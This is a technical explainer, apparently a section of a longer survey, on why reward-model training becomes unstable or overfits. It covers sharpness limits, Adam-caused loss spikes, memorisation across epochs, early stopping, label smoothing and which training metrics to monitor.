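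In their image classifiers, batch sharpness rose to about 2/η and stayed near it at every batch size. Full-batch sharpness levelled off below that, and the smaller the batch, the lower it levelled off. To find out which of the two measures limits training, they changed the settings partway through. Raising the step size η or shrinking the batch made the training loss surge, after which batch sharpness settled near the current 2/η. Before the change, full-batch sharpness was already below both the old and new values of 2/η, so the loss should not have surged if full-batch sharpness were the limit.

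Increasing the step size also distinguishes two kinds of up-and-down movement. If the weights are wandering because of gradient noise, they wander a little more widely after the increase and then settle. Weights that are overshooting because of curvature leave the region, and the loss surges. Surges also occurred without any change in settings, which Andreyev and Beneventano attribute to a chance run of minibatches with unusually high curvature.

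They left open why the full-batch sharpness settles where it does. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* offers an answer that amounts to adding minibatch noise to the full-batch model of u and S, with C now standing for the strength of the opposing effect because B is the batch size. For the sharpness S to hold steady, u², the squared displacement along the sharpest direction, must average A/C, with or without noise. Minibatch noise adds η²σᵤ² to the average of u² at every update, where σᵤ² is the variance of the minibatch gradient along that direction. To offset the addition, the factor (1 − ηS)² by which an update multiplies u² has to be slightly below 1, and that requires S to be below 2/η. Solving for the gap gives

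2/η − S ≈ ηCσᵤ²/(2A).

Smaller minibatches have a larger σᵤ², so they widen the gap. The experiments used 5,000 images and a step size of 0.01, so 2/η was 200. A simple fully connected network settled at a sharpness of 207.8 with full batches and 190.8 with minibatches of 50. A convolutional network settled at about 202 and 131, respectively. The gap should shrink in proportion to 1/B, where B is the batch size, but in the fully connected network it shrank somewhat faster, in proportion to B^(−1.27). The formula's absolute predictions are harder to check because A was often negative when measured at the current weights.

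Much of this may not apply to reward models. The main results in both papers come from training with squared-error losses and plain gradient steps. When the 2026 experiments switched the convolutional network to cross-entropy, the family that includes the Bradley-Terry loss, the network's sharpness peaked at around 95 and then fell to about 15, far below 200, and batch size made no real difference. The paper attributes this to the network soon fitting its small dataset almost perfectly. A reward model trained for one pass over conflicting labels would not fit its data that closely, so its behaviour could differ from both the squared-error and the cross-entropy results.

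### How Adam can cause a spike by itself

Reward models commonly train with AdamW, a variant of the Adam optimiser that also shrinks the weights slightly at each update. Adam can produce loss spikes even with full batches and constant curvature. It keeps two running averages for every weight, m for the gradient and v for the squared gradient:

m → β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v → β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w → w − ηm/(√v + ε)

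The decay rates β₁ and β₂, which typically default to 0.9 and 0.999, are unrelated to the curvature bound β. The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. Adam also corrects both averages for having started at zero, which matters mainly early on. Dividing by √v gives each weight an effective step of about η/√v, so a given gradient moves a weight further when its recent gradients have been small.

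Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, begin with a simple loss, L = θ²/2, which has one weight and a curvature of 1 everywhere. Gradient descent converges on it at any step size below 2. Adam's loss spiked at far smaller step sizes, always when η/√v reached about 38. The threshold is this high because the momentum average m raises the usual limit of 2 by a factor of (1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁), which is 19 when β₁ is 0.9.

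The sequence runs as follows:

1. The loss falls, and the gradient falls with it.
2. The gradient becomes so small that g² adds almost nothing to v. From then on v simply decays by the factor β₂ at each update. With β₂ at 0.99, the effective step doubles about every 138 updates.
3. The effective step becomes too long for the curvature. Each update now overshoots the minimum and lands farther away, so the gradient grows. But v keeps falling, because it can rise only when g² is larger than v itself. The loss climbs steeply.
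4. The gradient finally exceeds √v. The average turns upward and the effective step shrinks.
5. The effective step drops below the threshold, and the loss comes down again.

The lag in the third stage turns a small instability into a large spike. If the gradient is a thousandth of √v when the instability begins, it has to grow a thousandfold before v responds, and on this loss that means a millionfold increase in the loss. In one run with β₂ at 0.99, the effective step crossed the threshold at update 782, but v began rising only at update 845. With β₁ at 0.6 and β₂ at 0.5, v followed the gradient closely as it fell and rose, and the loss only oscillated.

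In a network with many weights, the equivalent of η/√v is the preconditioned curvature, a matrix made by dividing each row of the Hessian by √v + ε for the corresponding weight and multiplying the result by (1 − β₁)/(1 + β₁). Training becomes unstable in some direction when the largest eigenvalue of this matrix passes 2/η. The loss may not rise immediately, because it may still be falling in all the other directions. Bai and colleagues found that the curvature along the current gradient gives a better warning. In a small network, the largest eigenvalue crossed 2/η at update 179, but the curvature along the gradient crossed it at update 184, when the spike began. The loss started falling again at update 206. Raising ε to 0.1 at update 184 prevented the spike by limiting the effective step, although using a large ε from the start can slow training.

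They then looked for the same sequence in language models. A transformer with about 10 million weights had seven spikes. Before each one, v for the embedding weights and some of the attention weights decayed by a factor of 0.999003 per update, almost exactly the β₂ of 0.999. Minibatch noise made single curvature readings unreliable, so they took the lowest of three consecutive values, which exceeded 2/η at all seven spikes and nowhere else. This indicator needs the value from the following update, so it can confirm a spike as it starts but cannot forecast it.

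Lowering β₂ to 0.9 was effective against the spikes in that model. In a larger model, with 187 million weights and 100 billion tokens of training text, spikes became less frequent as β₂ fell from 0.999 to 0.9 to 0.85. Lowering the learning rate is less reliable. For the one-weight loss, a learning rate that decays as a power of time (slower than 1/t) provably cannot keep Adam stable if β₂ is close enough to 1, because v can decay faster than η does.

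The β₂ comparisons are the strongest evidence because they vary the suspected cause and the spikes change with it. But the full proof covers only a single weight, and most of the curvature measurements used full batches. Bai and colleagues accept that the shape of the loss probably also contributes in large models. Many large language models already train with β₂ at 0.95 or lower, so their remaining spikes may have other causes.

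In a reward model run of 500 updates with β₂ at 0.999, the first squared gradient still has about 60% of the weight of the last one, so v responds slowly throughout. It is unknown whether the gradients get small enough in so few updates to start the sequence. Noisy labels make this less likely because they keep minibatch gradients, and therefore v, from shrinking very far.

### Telling the patterns apart in the log

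A single high loss reading is little evidence of instability. With minibatches of 64 pairs and a standard deviation of 0.5 in the loss per pair, chance alone would put about four of 3,000 readings more than 0.19 above the average. Instability produces several consecutive high readings, even though each comes from different pairs, and the gradient norm (the length of the minibatch gradient) usually jumps at the same time.

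The training loss can recover from a spike whether or not the spike did harm. Bai and colleagues trained a small transformer on 1,800 sequences and tested it on 200 others. After some spikes, both losses resumed their decline. After others, the training loss recovered, but the test loss either fell sharply in a model that had been overfitting or stopped improving in a model that had been doing well. In the worst case, neither loss recovered. The curvature along the gradient had crossed 2/η every time, so the crossing didn't predict which outcome would follow.

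The table gives the usual signs of four patterns in a reward model's training log. Low-precision arithmetic or a faulty batch of data can also produce the two unstable patterns.

| Pattern | Training loss | Other signs | Usual cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fluctuation | Rises at nearly half of all updates, with no run of extreme readings | Averages over 50 or more updates are level or falling; the gradient norm stays in its usual range | Some minibatches are harder than others |
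| Brief spike | Stays far above its usual range for several updates, then returns | The gradient norm jumps; with Adam, gradients may have been unusually small beforehand | The effective step was too long for the curvature |
| Lasting divergence | Climbs and stays high, possibly above the 0.693 of a model that ties every pair | Held-out loss rises too and does not recover | Instability has moved the weights to a region from which training does not return |
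| Drop at an epoch boundary | Steps down when a new pass begins, for example at update 1,000 with 8,000 pairs in minibatches of 8 | Held-out loss shows no matching drop and may rise | The model has memorised some of the pairs, which it is now meeting again |

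## Why reward models get worse while their training loss falls

When a reward model starts a second pass through its preference pairs, the training loss often drops at once, while the held-out loss stays level or rises. The optimiser is working correctly, since it only lowers the loss on the training pairs. The model can still get worse on new pairs, either because its scores spread further apart without ranking responses any better, which makes its probabilities overconfident, or because its weights fit noise in individual labels.

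### Wider gaps, same ranking

Once a model ranks every training pair correctly, scaling up all its scores lowers the loss on every pair. The loss never reaches zero, so scaling the scores up further always lowers it more. Lambert notes that the usual form of the Bradley-Terry model puts no limit on the scores.

A reward model misranks some of the pairs it wasn't trained on. Suppose it ranks every training pair correctly but only 72% of held-out pairs, and the two scores in every pair differ by the same amount, m. The training loss is log(1 + e^(−m)). The loss on a misranked pair is higher by m, so the held-out loss is log(1 + e^(−m)) + 0.28m.

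| Score gap m | Implied chance of being right | Training loss | Held-out loss | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.474 | 0.614 | 72% |
| 0.94 | 72% | 0.330 | 0.593 | 72% |
| 2 | 88% | 0.127 | 0.687 | 72% |
| 4 | 98% | 0.018 | 1.138 | 72% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.0003 | 2.240 | 72% |

The held-out loss is lowest when the probability implied by the model's scores equals its actual accuracy on held-out pairs. As the score gap between the two answers grows beyond that point, the training loss can fall by at most another 0.33, while the held-out loss rises without limit. Soon after the gap passes 2, the held-out loss is higher than that of a model that gives every answer the same score.

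Overconfident scores also affect the language model that trains on them. Developers usually maximise the score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, write the best solution as

π(answer) ∝ π₀(answer) · e^(λ · score),

where π₀ is the starting model's probability for the answer and a larger λ means a weaker penalty. Doubling every score has the same effect as doubling λ. If two answers start out equally likely and λ is 1, a gap of 1 makes the language model give the higher-scoring one 73% of the time, and a gap of 4 makes it 98%. A developer can undo uniform growth by rescaling the scores, but in practice some scores grow much more than others.

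### The ideal stopping point

Human annotators disagree, but this rarely puts contradictory labels in the training data, because two annotators seldom judge the same two answers. If the feature differences are linearly independent across pairs, a linear layer can fit every training label, including wrong ones.

Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, worked out what gradient descent does in this situation. Their results apply to a reward model with fixed features because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, training on preference pairs is logistic regression on reward differences. They make strong assumptions:

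- The feature differences x follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero. A mean of zero is natural if each pair's two answers come in random order, but nothing guarantees the Gaussian shape.
- The model is well specified, meaning that some true weights w* give exactly the right probability, σ(x·w*), for every pair.
- The pairs are independent. Pairs from one ranking, which share answers, break this assumption.

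They were mainly interested in data with noisy labels and enough feature directions to fit all of them.

If training never stops, the weights grow without limit while their direction approaches the one with the largest margin. A model with that direction misranks a fraction of new pairs, and its loss on those pairs grows with the length of the weights, as in the table. The logistic risk, the expected Bradley-Terry loss on a new pair, therefore goes to infinity. The calibration error, the average squared difference between the model's probability and the true one, never falls below a positive constant.

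Stopping at the right time avoids both problems. Let wₖ be the true weights restricted to the k directions that contribute most to the score differences. With a small enough step size the training loss falls at every update, and the rule is to stop at the first update where it is no higher than the loss of wₖ on the same pairs. With probability at least 1 − δ, the logistic risk then exceeds the lowest possible risk by at most a constant times

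ln(n/δ) · √(max{1, V‖wₖ‖²} / n) + Rₖ,

where n is the number of pairs, V is the total variance of the features, and Rₖ is the variance of the part of the true score difference that wₖ leaves out. Including more directions shrinks Rₖ but can lengthen wₖ. If k grows slowly enough with n, both terms go to zero, so the model's probabilities approach the true ones and its accuracy approaches the best possible.

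The proof rests on an inequality that holds for any comparison weights u, after t updates with step size η:

‖w_t − u‖² / (2ηt) + L(w_t) ≤ L(u) + ‖u‖² / (2ηt).

Until the training loss L(w_t) drops below L(u), the inequality keeps w_t within a distance ‖u‖ of u. The norm of w_t is therefore at most 2‖u‖, which keeps the scores moderate.

In the earlier example with a quarter of the labels flipped, the correct model has a training loss of about 0.562. The ideal run stops when its training loss falls to roughly that level, long before the loss flattens out. A developer can't apply this rule directly because it depends on the true weights. Annotator agreement gives a rough idea of the noise, but annotators disagree much more on some pairs than on others. Wu and colleagues therefore present their theorem as a guarantee for an optimally tuned stopping time, not as a practical algorithm.

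The guarantee also weakens if no weights give the right probabilities. A similar risk bound still holds for well-behaved features, with w* now meaning the best available weights, but it no longer implies good calibration or accuracy.

The held-out loss grows toward infinity slowly. On separable data with a fixed step size η, the training loss after t updates is roughly proportional to 1/(ηt), and a small loss is about e^(−gap), where the gap is the difference in reward between the preferred and rejected responses. Ten times as many updates therefore widen the gap by about ln 10, or 2.3. With 28% of new pairs misranked, that adds about 0.64 to the held-out loss. A run of 3,000 updates will end far from the limit, but a gap of 4 is enough to nearly double the held-out loss from its minimum.

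### When accuracy falls as well

Score growth alone doesn't change accuracy, but fitting wrong labels can lower it, because the weights have to turn away from the best direction. Wu and colleagues studied a class of problems in which only a few directions matter and the features vary in somewhat more directions than there are training pairs. They proved that any model that fits all the training labels has an excess error rate of at least order 1/√(ln n), where n is the number of pairs. Halving that bound requires raising n to the fourth power, for example from 10,000 pairs to 10 quadrillion. With early stopping, the number of pairs needed grows only polynomially in the inverse of the target excess error.

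One simulation used 1,000 examples and 2,000 feature dimensions, and only 100 of those dimensions affected the labels. When gradient descent was stopped at an appropriate point, both the logistic risk and the error rate came close to the best possible. Both got worse once it began to fit every label.

The accuracy result is less general than the calibration result. In some high-dimensional problems, a model fits every noisy label and still predicts well, which is called benign overfitting. Even then, under the assumptions above, the model's probabilities become overconfident if training continues indefinitely.

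### Stopping as a penalty on long weights

Early stopping has much the same effect as an L2 penalty, which adds (λ/2)‖w‖² to the training loss. (This λ is unrelated to the one in the language-model formula.) Wu and colleagues compared the weights after t updates from zero, with a step size η of at most 1/β, to the weights that minimise the penalised loss at λ = 1/(ηt). For any convex, β-smooth loss, the two weight vectors are within 45 degrees of each other, and the stopped one is between 0.585 and 3.415 times as long as the penalised one. With a step size of 1, stopping after 500 updates corresponds to λ = 0.002, and training for another 500 halves λ.

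This correspondence is loose because a threefold difference in length could turn a score gap of 1 into a gap of 3. On separable data, the paths get closer over time under a commonly used condition on the pairs closest to the decision boundary. When that condition fails, the paths can drift apart, as Wu and colleagues show with an example of two data points.

For a reward model that starts from a trained language model, the closest equivalent would be a penalty on the distance from the starting weights. AdamW's weight decay pulls the weights towards zero instead, so it can't simply replace early stopping. The theorem also requires a convex loss, which a deep network does not have.

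### One comparison against a hundred

Zhu and colleagues trace overfitting to uneven data, in which some answers are compared many times and others rarely. They replace the neural network with a table that holds one adjustable score per answer.

In one example, the best of three answers has a true score of 1 and the other two have 0. The data compare the best answer with the second 1,000 times and with the third only once. The best answer has a 73% chance of winning that single comparison. Whichever answer wins, the loss keeps falling as the winner's learned score rises further above the loser's. If the third answer wins, which happens 27% of the time, training therefore raises its score above the best answer's without limit, and a language model that maximised these scores would produce the third answer every time.

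They prove that for any dataset of more than 500 comparisons, there is a three-answer problem in which full training has at least a 9% chance of pushing the expected loss on new comparisons above any chosen level. The 9% is roughly the 37% chance that the rare pair appears exactly once times the 27% chance that its label is wrong.

A single update behaves quite differently. If all scores start equal, every comparison raises the winner and lowers the loser by the same amount, because σ(0) − 1 is −0.5 for every pair. After one full-batch step,

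score(a) − score(b) = α [(wins of a − losses of a) − (wins of b − losses of b)],

where α is proportional to the step size. The scores depend on net wins, so an answer with few comparisons can't move far.

Take one answer that won its only comparison and another that won 60 of 100, both against the same reference answer with a score fixed at 0. The first has 1 net win and the second has 20. If each comparison moves a tied score by 0.01, continued training gives these scores:

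| Updates | Won 1 of 1 | Won 60 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 45 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| 1,000 | 2.90 | 0.41 |

The second answer's score soon settles at ln(60/40), or 0.41, which matches its 60% win rate. The first answer's score keeps rising and passes the second's after about 45 updates. By update 1,000, it implies a 95% chance of beating the reference answer, based on one comparison.

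Net wins are a crude measure too. An answer that won 18 of 20 comparisons has 16 net wins, so one update ranks it below an answer that won 60 of 100 and has 20, even though the first won 90% of its comparisons and the second only 60%. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the one-step estimate may be far from the true reward. The best time to stop is after the scores based on many comparisons have settled but before those based on few comparisons grow large.

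A real reward model has no separate score for each answer, but a linear layer behaves similarly. Starting from zero, one full-batch step sets its weights to η/2 times the average feature difference between preferred and rejected answers. A feature that distinguishes preferred answers in thousands of pairs gets a substantial weight, while a feature peculiar to one pair gets almost none. The theorem illustrates why short training helps, but it doesn't show that one epoch is the right length, because one epoch contains hundreds of updates.

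### What repeated passes do to real reward models

During the first pass, the training program computes the loss on each minibatch before the model learns from it. If the pairs are independent, this training loss is an unbiased estimate of the current loss on new pairs, so a steady fall means real improvement. From the second pass on, the model has already trained on every pair, so the training loss can fall without improvement on new pairs. Near-duplicates can cause the same problem within one pass, as they did when OpenAI shuffled pairs from the same rankings to train InstructGPT's reward model.

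In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained reward models on two datasets of human preferences. PRISM has 57,900 pairs of answers from 21 language models, and the English subset of COMMUNITY has 137,000 pairs from a single model. The reward models started from Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion weights. The researchers used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the full network, so only about 2% of the weights changed.

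For each dataset they trained 25 reward models on different subsets, holding out each user's pairs from five of them. No user's preferences could therefore leak from the training set into the held-out set. Held-out accuracy was best after the first epoch:

| Dataset | After one epoch | After three epochs |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 65% | 63% |
| COMMUNITY | 72% | 69% |

On PRISM, the training loss dropped sharply after each epoch, and the average gradient norm rose. The same pattern continued in five runs of ten epochs. Verhoeven and colleagues report substantially worse validation results for longer runs. They chose to train for three epochs so that they could study memorisation after the model had passed its best point.

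These drops of two and three percentage points are modest, but earlier research suggests that LoRA memorises less than full fine-tuning, so a model trained without LoRA might decline faster. The learning rate stayed constant after a short warm-up, and lowering it during training might have softened the decline.

To measure memorisation, Verhoeven and colleagues took the average probability that the reward models gave a pair's preferred answer when the pair was in the training set, and compared it with the average when the pair was held out. Being in the training set raised the probability most for pairs that users had considered clear-cut. On PRISM, the training-set probability rose steadily with the difference between the user's two ratings, but the held-out probability barely changed. The paper attributes this to the model lowering its loss by widening the reward gap on pairs it already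 ranks correctly by a comfortable margin, which fits the mechanism in the first table.

The loss used on PRISM included a term based on the difference in ratings, which may confound the result. COMMUNITY had no such ratings, and Verhoeven and colleagues estimated how clear-cut its pairs were from different users' choices. The same pattern appeared in COMMUNITY, so the extra term can't be the whole explanation. The analysis finds associations but does not establish what causes memorisation.

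The models also memorised exceptions to their shortcuts. They generally favoured long answers, so when a user preferred a very short one, they tended to rank the pair correctly only if they had trained on it. A partial repeat on PRISM with a model three times larger gave similar results. The larger model memorised slightly more and did little better on unseen pairs.

Zhu and colleagues trained reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on labels generated by a larger reward model, so the Bradley-Terry assumption held exactly. With ordinary training, the models still began to overfit after one or two epochs.

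*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which describes the training of a family of reasoning models, also reports that a single epoch worked best, in this case for a much larger reward model with 72 billion weights. The team tried longer schedules too. The observation goes back at least to InstructGPT (2022), which Zhu and colleagues cite for the finding that test loss can rise after one epoch. The InstructGPT team also found training unstable with 175 billion weights, but that was a separate problem.

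After its reward model collapsed on the second epoch, the *Command A* team trained longer by using more data. The first stage was one epoch on about 4 million lower-quality samples, which an ensemble of reward models had relabelled. The second stage used about 350,000 high-quality samples, with a peak learning rate about 13 times lower and a batch size of 16 instead of 1,024. When the ensemble's label for one of these high-quality samples contradicted the human label, the team moved the sample to the first stage. The finished model scored 92.7% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, but that score reflects the whole recipe, so we can't tell from it which part prevented the collapse. The first stage does suggest that repeating data contributes more to the collapse than the number of updates does.

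Other reward models have been trained for more than one epoch, but under different conditions. *OR Else* trained its reward model for three epochs, but with only about a million trainable weights on a frozen language model, which leaves less room for memorisation. Zhu and colleagues trained a full network for several epochs without the usual rise in held-out loss, but they changed the labels between passes.

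### Limiting the scores instead of the training time

A developer can also change the loss so that the scores stop growing, but not every penalty on scores does this. Verhoeven and colleagues used a centring penalty, and their models still got worse. Such a penalty usually squares the sum of the two scores in a pair, so scores of 30 and −30 are not penalised. It stops the average score from drifting but does not limit the gap between the two scores.

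Label smoothing replaces the label 1 with a slightly lower target, such as 0.9. The loss on an isolated pair is lowest when the model gives the preferred answer a 90% chance, which corresponds to a reward gap of ln 9, or about 2.2. *Command A* used a target of 0.999 for its most reliable labels, which still allows a gap of 6.9, and 0.5 for ties. Smoothing also distorts probabilities that were already correct. If annotators prefer an answer 75% of the time, a target of 0.9 lowers the best prediction from 75% to 70%.

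A more elaborate objective appears in Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*. Their reward model gives each answer a confidence as well as a score, and reads example preferences alongside the prompt. For each pair it produces a Beta distribution, a distribution over the possible values of the preference probability. The loss is

−E[log z] + λ · KL(Beta(μτ, (1 − μ)τ) ‖ Beta(1, 1)),

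where z is the preference probability, μ its mean, τ the concentration of the distribution around that mean, and KL the Kullback-Leibler divergence from a uniform distribution. Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. Hong and colleagues proved that, for a single pair with freely adjustable outputs, the loss has exactly one minimum:

μ = (1 + 1/λ) / (2 + 1/λ),  τ = 2 + 1/λ.

At λ = 1, the model should give the preferred answer a probability of 2/3, which is also the standard Bayesian estimate after one win, starting from a uniform prior. At λ = 0.1, the probability is 11/12, which corresponds to a reward gap of 2.4.

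The table compares these methods on the two answers from the earlier example. It gives the scores each method eventually reaches, or its scores at the stopping point, with the reference answer again fixed at 0.

| Method | Won 1 of 1 | Won 60 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry loss, no stopping | No limit | 0.41 |
| Bradley-Terry loss, stopped after 10 updates | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Penalty equal to the squared score, added once per answer to the total loss | 0.22 | 0.37 |
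| Penalty of 0.05 times the squared score, added for every comparison | 1.63 | 0.29 |
| Label smoothing with a target of 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.32 |
| KL-regularised loss, λ = 1 | 0.69 | 0.13 |
| KL-regularised loss, λ = 0.1 | 2.40 | 0.34 |

Every method except the first keeps the scores finite, but only early stopping and the penalty on the total loss rank the well-tested answer first. Those two account for the amount of evidence, since a hundred comparisons outweigh a fixed penalty far more easily than one does. Smoothing and the KL term apply to every comparison, so they grow with the evidence. They limit the error a memorised label can cause, but the model still ranks a wrongly labelled pair in the wrong order. In a neural network, pairs share features, so other pairs may correct some of these errors.

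Hong and colleagues found that the KL term helps. They reversed a varying share of the example preferences and checked how closely the model's choices followed that share. With 32 examples, the average discrepancy was 0.26 for a Bradley-Terry loss, 0.25 for their loss without the KL term, and 0.14 with a fixed KL term. Weakening the term as the number of examples grew reduced the discrepancy to 0.10. This test measures how well the model adapts to examples in its input, not whether it can train for several epochs without overfitting.

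Zhu and colleagues address the evidence problem by changing the labels as training proceeds. After each epoch, their method, iterative data smoothing, replaces each label y with

(1 − β)y + βp,

where p is the model's current probability for the answer that originally won. They set β to 0.7 for neural networks. If the model gives the winner an 80% chance, the label moves from 1 to 0.86. If the label was wrong and the model gives the supposed winner only 20%, it moves to 0.44, and the next epoch will favour the other answer. With suitable step sizes, the scores of frequently compared answers settle before their labels have changed much, while for rare answers the labels move towards one half before the scores have grown.

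In the neural-network experiments, the loss under this method kept falling until it converged. Checkpoint selection may be part of the reason, because the team found that restoring the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss at the end of each epoch helped. Without this step, a bad set of revised labels could damage the model. This is a rare case of rollback in reward-model training, and it avoids repeating the same overfitting because the labels change between passes.

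The smoothing method still requires choosing a training length. Zhu and colleagues proved that in the continuous-time version of their model, the only resting point is where both answers in every pair have the same score and every label is one half. Their accuracy guarantee applies to the period after the scores of well-tested answers have settled and before the smoothing has erased the labels.

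## Which quantity to monitor

After each epoch, Zhu and colleagues restored the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. They would sometimes have chosen a different checkpoint if they had monitored accuracy, the spread of the scores or a public benchmark instead. The monitored quantity determines which failures a stopping or rollback rule can catch, and how soon.

### Training loss and gradient norm

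Monitoring the training loss requires no extra computation, because the program already computes it at every update. The loss responds to instability within a few updates, but from the second pass through the data on, it can't reveal overfitting. A rule that waits for the training loss to stop falling would therefore let an overfitting model keep training.

Monitoring the gradient norm also requires no extra computation. A jump in the norm helps confirm instability, though the norm gives only a weak warning before a spike. It is a poor guide to overfitting, because the rise that Verhoeven and colleagues saw after each epoch doesn't show when the model performed best.

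### Why held-out loss and accuracy disagree

Scoring the held-out pairs gives both loss and accuracy. Either can show overfitting at the first check after it begins, if the change exceeds the sampling error. The checkpoint with the lowest loss often isn't the one with the highest accuracy, because loss depends on the size of the score gaps and accuracy depends only on their sign.

Here are two checkpoints from a hypothetical run. To keep the arithmetic simple, each has the same score gap on every pair.

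| | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out pairs ranked correctly | 70% | 74% |
| Score gap | 0.85 | 3 |
| Implied chance of being right | 70% | 95% |
| Held-out loss | 0.611 | 0.829 |
| Held-out loss after rescaling the scores | 0.611 | 0.573 |

The later checkpoint ranks more pairs correctly, yet its loss is above 0.693, the loss of a model that gives both responses in every pair the same score. It misranks 26% of pairs, each with a loss of 3.05. A rule based on held-out loss would keep the earlier checkpoint, and one based on accuracy would keep the later one.

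The better choice depends partly on the use. In best-of-n sampling, only the order of the scores matters, and Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it. In reinforcement learning, the gaps between scores also set how strongly training pushes the language model towards one answer over another. But most of the later checkpoint's problem is easy to fix. Multiplying all its scores by 0.35 lowers its held-out loss to 0.573, below the earlier checkpoint's, without changing the order of any pair.

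### Stopping on ranking quality and repairing confidence afterwards

Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, build a stopping rule on this repair. They start from a standard decomposition that holds for the Bradley-Terry loss and for any other loss that is lowest, on average, at the true probabilities:

expected loss = refinement error + calibration error.

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, it should be right on 90% of the pairs where it gives its choice a 90% probability. Calibration error is the part of the loss caused by mismatches between the two. Refinement error is the loss that would remain after the best possible remapping of the model's probabilities, so it measures how poorly the model distinguishes the two outcomes.

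Finding the best possible relabelling on a small held-out set would itself overfit. Berta and colleagues therefore allow only temperature scaling, which adjusts a single number. For a reward model, that number is a factor s that multiplies every score difference dᵢ, and the monitored quantity becomes

min over s of (1/n) Σ log(1 + e^(−s·dᵢ)).

The difference between the ordinary held-out loss and this minimum estimates the calibration error. For the later checkpoint in the table, it is 0.829 − 0.573 = 0.256. Searching for s takes almost no extra compute, because the program already has the score differences and the function is convex in s. A general binary classifier may also need a constant added to its scores, but a reward model trained on preference pairs doesn't, because the order of the two answers in each pair is arbitrary.

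The rescaled loss also contains information that accuracy lacks. Suppose two reward models both rank 72% of held-out pairs correctly. The first has the same score gap on every pair, and its rescaled loss is 0.593. The second has wide gaps on half the pairs, where it is right 90% of the time, and narrow gaps on the rest, where it is right 54% of the time. If its gaps match those rates, its loss is 0.508. The second model's loss is lower because the size of its gaps indicates which rankings are more likely to be correct.

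Berta and colleagues found that refinement and calibration error reach their lowest points at different times. In one image classifier, calibration error began to rise while refinement error was still falling. Ordinary validation loss was lowest between those two points, at an epoch that was best for neither. Their rule is to keep the checkpoint with the lowest rescaled loss and then apply the scaling factor permanently.

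One study trained two image-classifier designs on three datasets, ten times each, and compared the loss on test images. Stopping on validation loss and then rescaling the model gave a better test loss than stopping alone, and stopping on the rescaled loss was better still. Stopping on accuracy was less consistent. The study also compared the rules on 196 tabular datasets, using two kinds of neural network and a decision-tree method. On the 65 datasets with at least 10,000 examples, stopping on the rescaled loss helped in most cases, while stopping on accuracy often gave a poor test loss even after rescaling. On small or easy datasets, the results were too noisy to clearly favour any rule.

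The theory applies quite directly to a linear reward layer. If the feature differences for the two labels follow Gaussian distributions with opposite means and the same covariance, refinement error depends only on the direction of the weights, while calibration error also depends on their length. Rescaling the weights by the right factor then always removes the calibration error completely. Ordinary held-out loss therefore changes whether overfitting lengthens the weights or turns them away from the best direction, while the rescaled loss changes only when they turn.

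Another reason to leave scale out of the stopping rule is that developers normally correct a uniform error of scale anyway, when they normalise the scores or tune the penalty that limits how far the language model moves.

However, Berta and colleagues did not test reward models, and their rule could miss scores that have grown too large on just a few answers. Rescaling multiplies every score by the same positive factor, so it cannot correct these errors. In the earlier example, it would still rank the answer that won its only comparison above the one that won 60 of 100. The rescaled loss averages over held-out pairs, whereas training a language model against the reward model favours the answers with the most inflated scores. In Berta and colleagues' image example, the rule also led to longer training than ordinary early stopping, which would give a reward model more time to memorise such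 cases.

### The level of the scores

Adding the same constant to every score changes neither the loss nor the accuracy. In exact arithmetic, it also has no effect on the language model's training, because the training algorithm compares each score with an average of the scores. But computers round, so this constant offset can still matter and needs its own check.

Many training programs use bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with eight significant binary digits. Between 1 and 2, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.008 apart. The spacing doubles with each power of two, so between 64 and 128 they are 0.5 apart. If a reward model scores two answers 1.1 and 1.2, the stored scores still differ by about 0.1. If its scores have drifted upwards by 99, the same answers score 100.1 and 100.2, and both are stored as 100.0. The answers then appear equally good, and subtracting 99 afterwards does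 not restore the difference. This example is calculated from the number format, not taken from a real run. Computing the final score in 32-bit numbers avoids the problem, because their spacing near 100 is less than 0.00001.

The average score can hide a large offset, because the offset can differ between prompts. For example, scores near 100 on coding prompts and near −100 on poetry prompts can average to zero. A safer check takes the largest absolute score in the held-out set and compares the floating-point spacing at that size with the typical score gap between two answers. This check needs no labels and can detect the problem at the first evaluation after the drift.

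### The spread of the scores

The spread of a reward model's scores can be too wide or too narrow. If the gaps between scores keep growing while accuracy stays level, that is a sign of overconfidence. If the gaps are too small on the language model's own answers, the language model learns more slowly.

The experiments by Razin and colleagues show how to measure the second problem. They trained five reward models for the same language model, which has 2.8 billion weights. Each reward model's training pairs combined the language model's own answers and an existing dataset in a different proportion, and a larger reward model labelled all the pairs. They also included an artificial reward model that ranked answers the same way as the labelling model but with smaller gaps between scores. They put all six models on a common scale, because multiplying a model's scores would otherwise increase their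 variance without separating the answers any better. Four of the six are shown here.

| Reward model | Variance on the language model's answers | Accuracy on the language model's answers | Accuracy on dataset answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the language model's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an equal mix | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on dataset answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
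| Perfect ranking, compressed gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

Variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the improvement in true reward, as measured by the larger model, after one epoch of reinforcement learning. The correlation for accuracy was −0.28 on the language model's answers and −0.51 on dataset answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These figures are rough because there were so few models, and the accuracy correlations are lowered by the artificial model, which was built to be accurate but ineffective for training.

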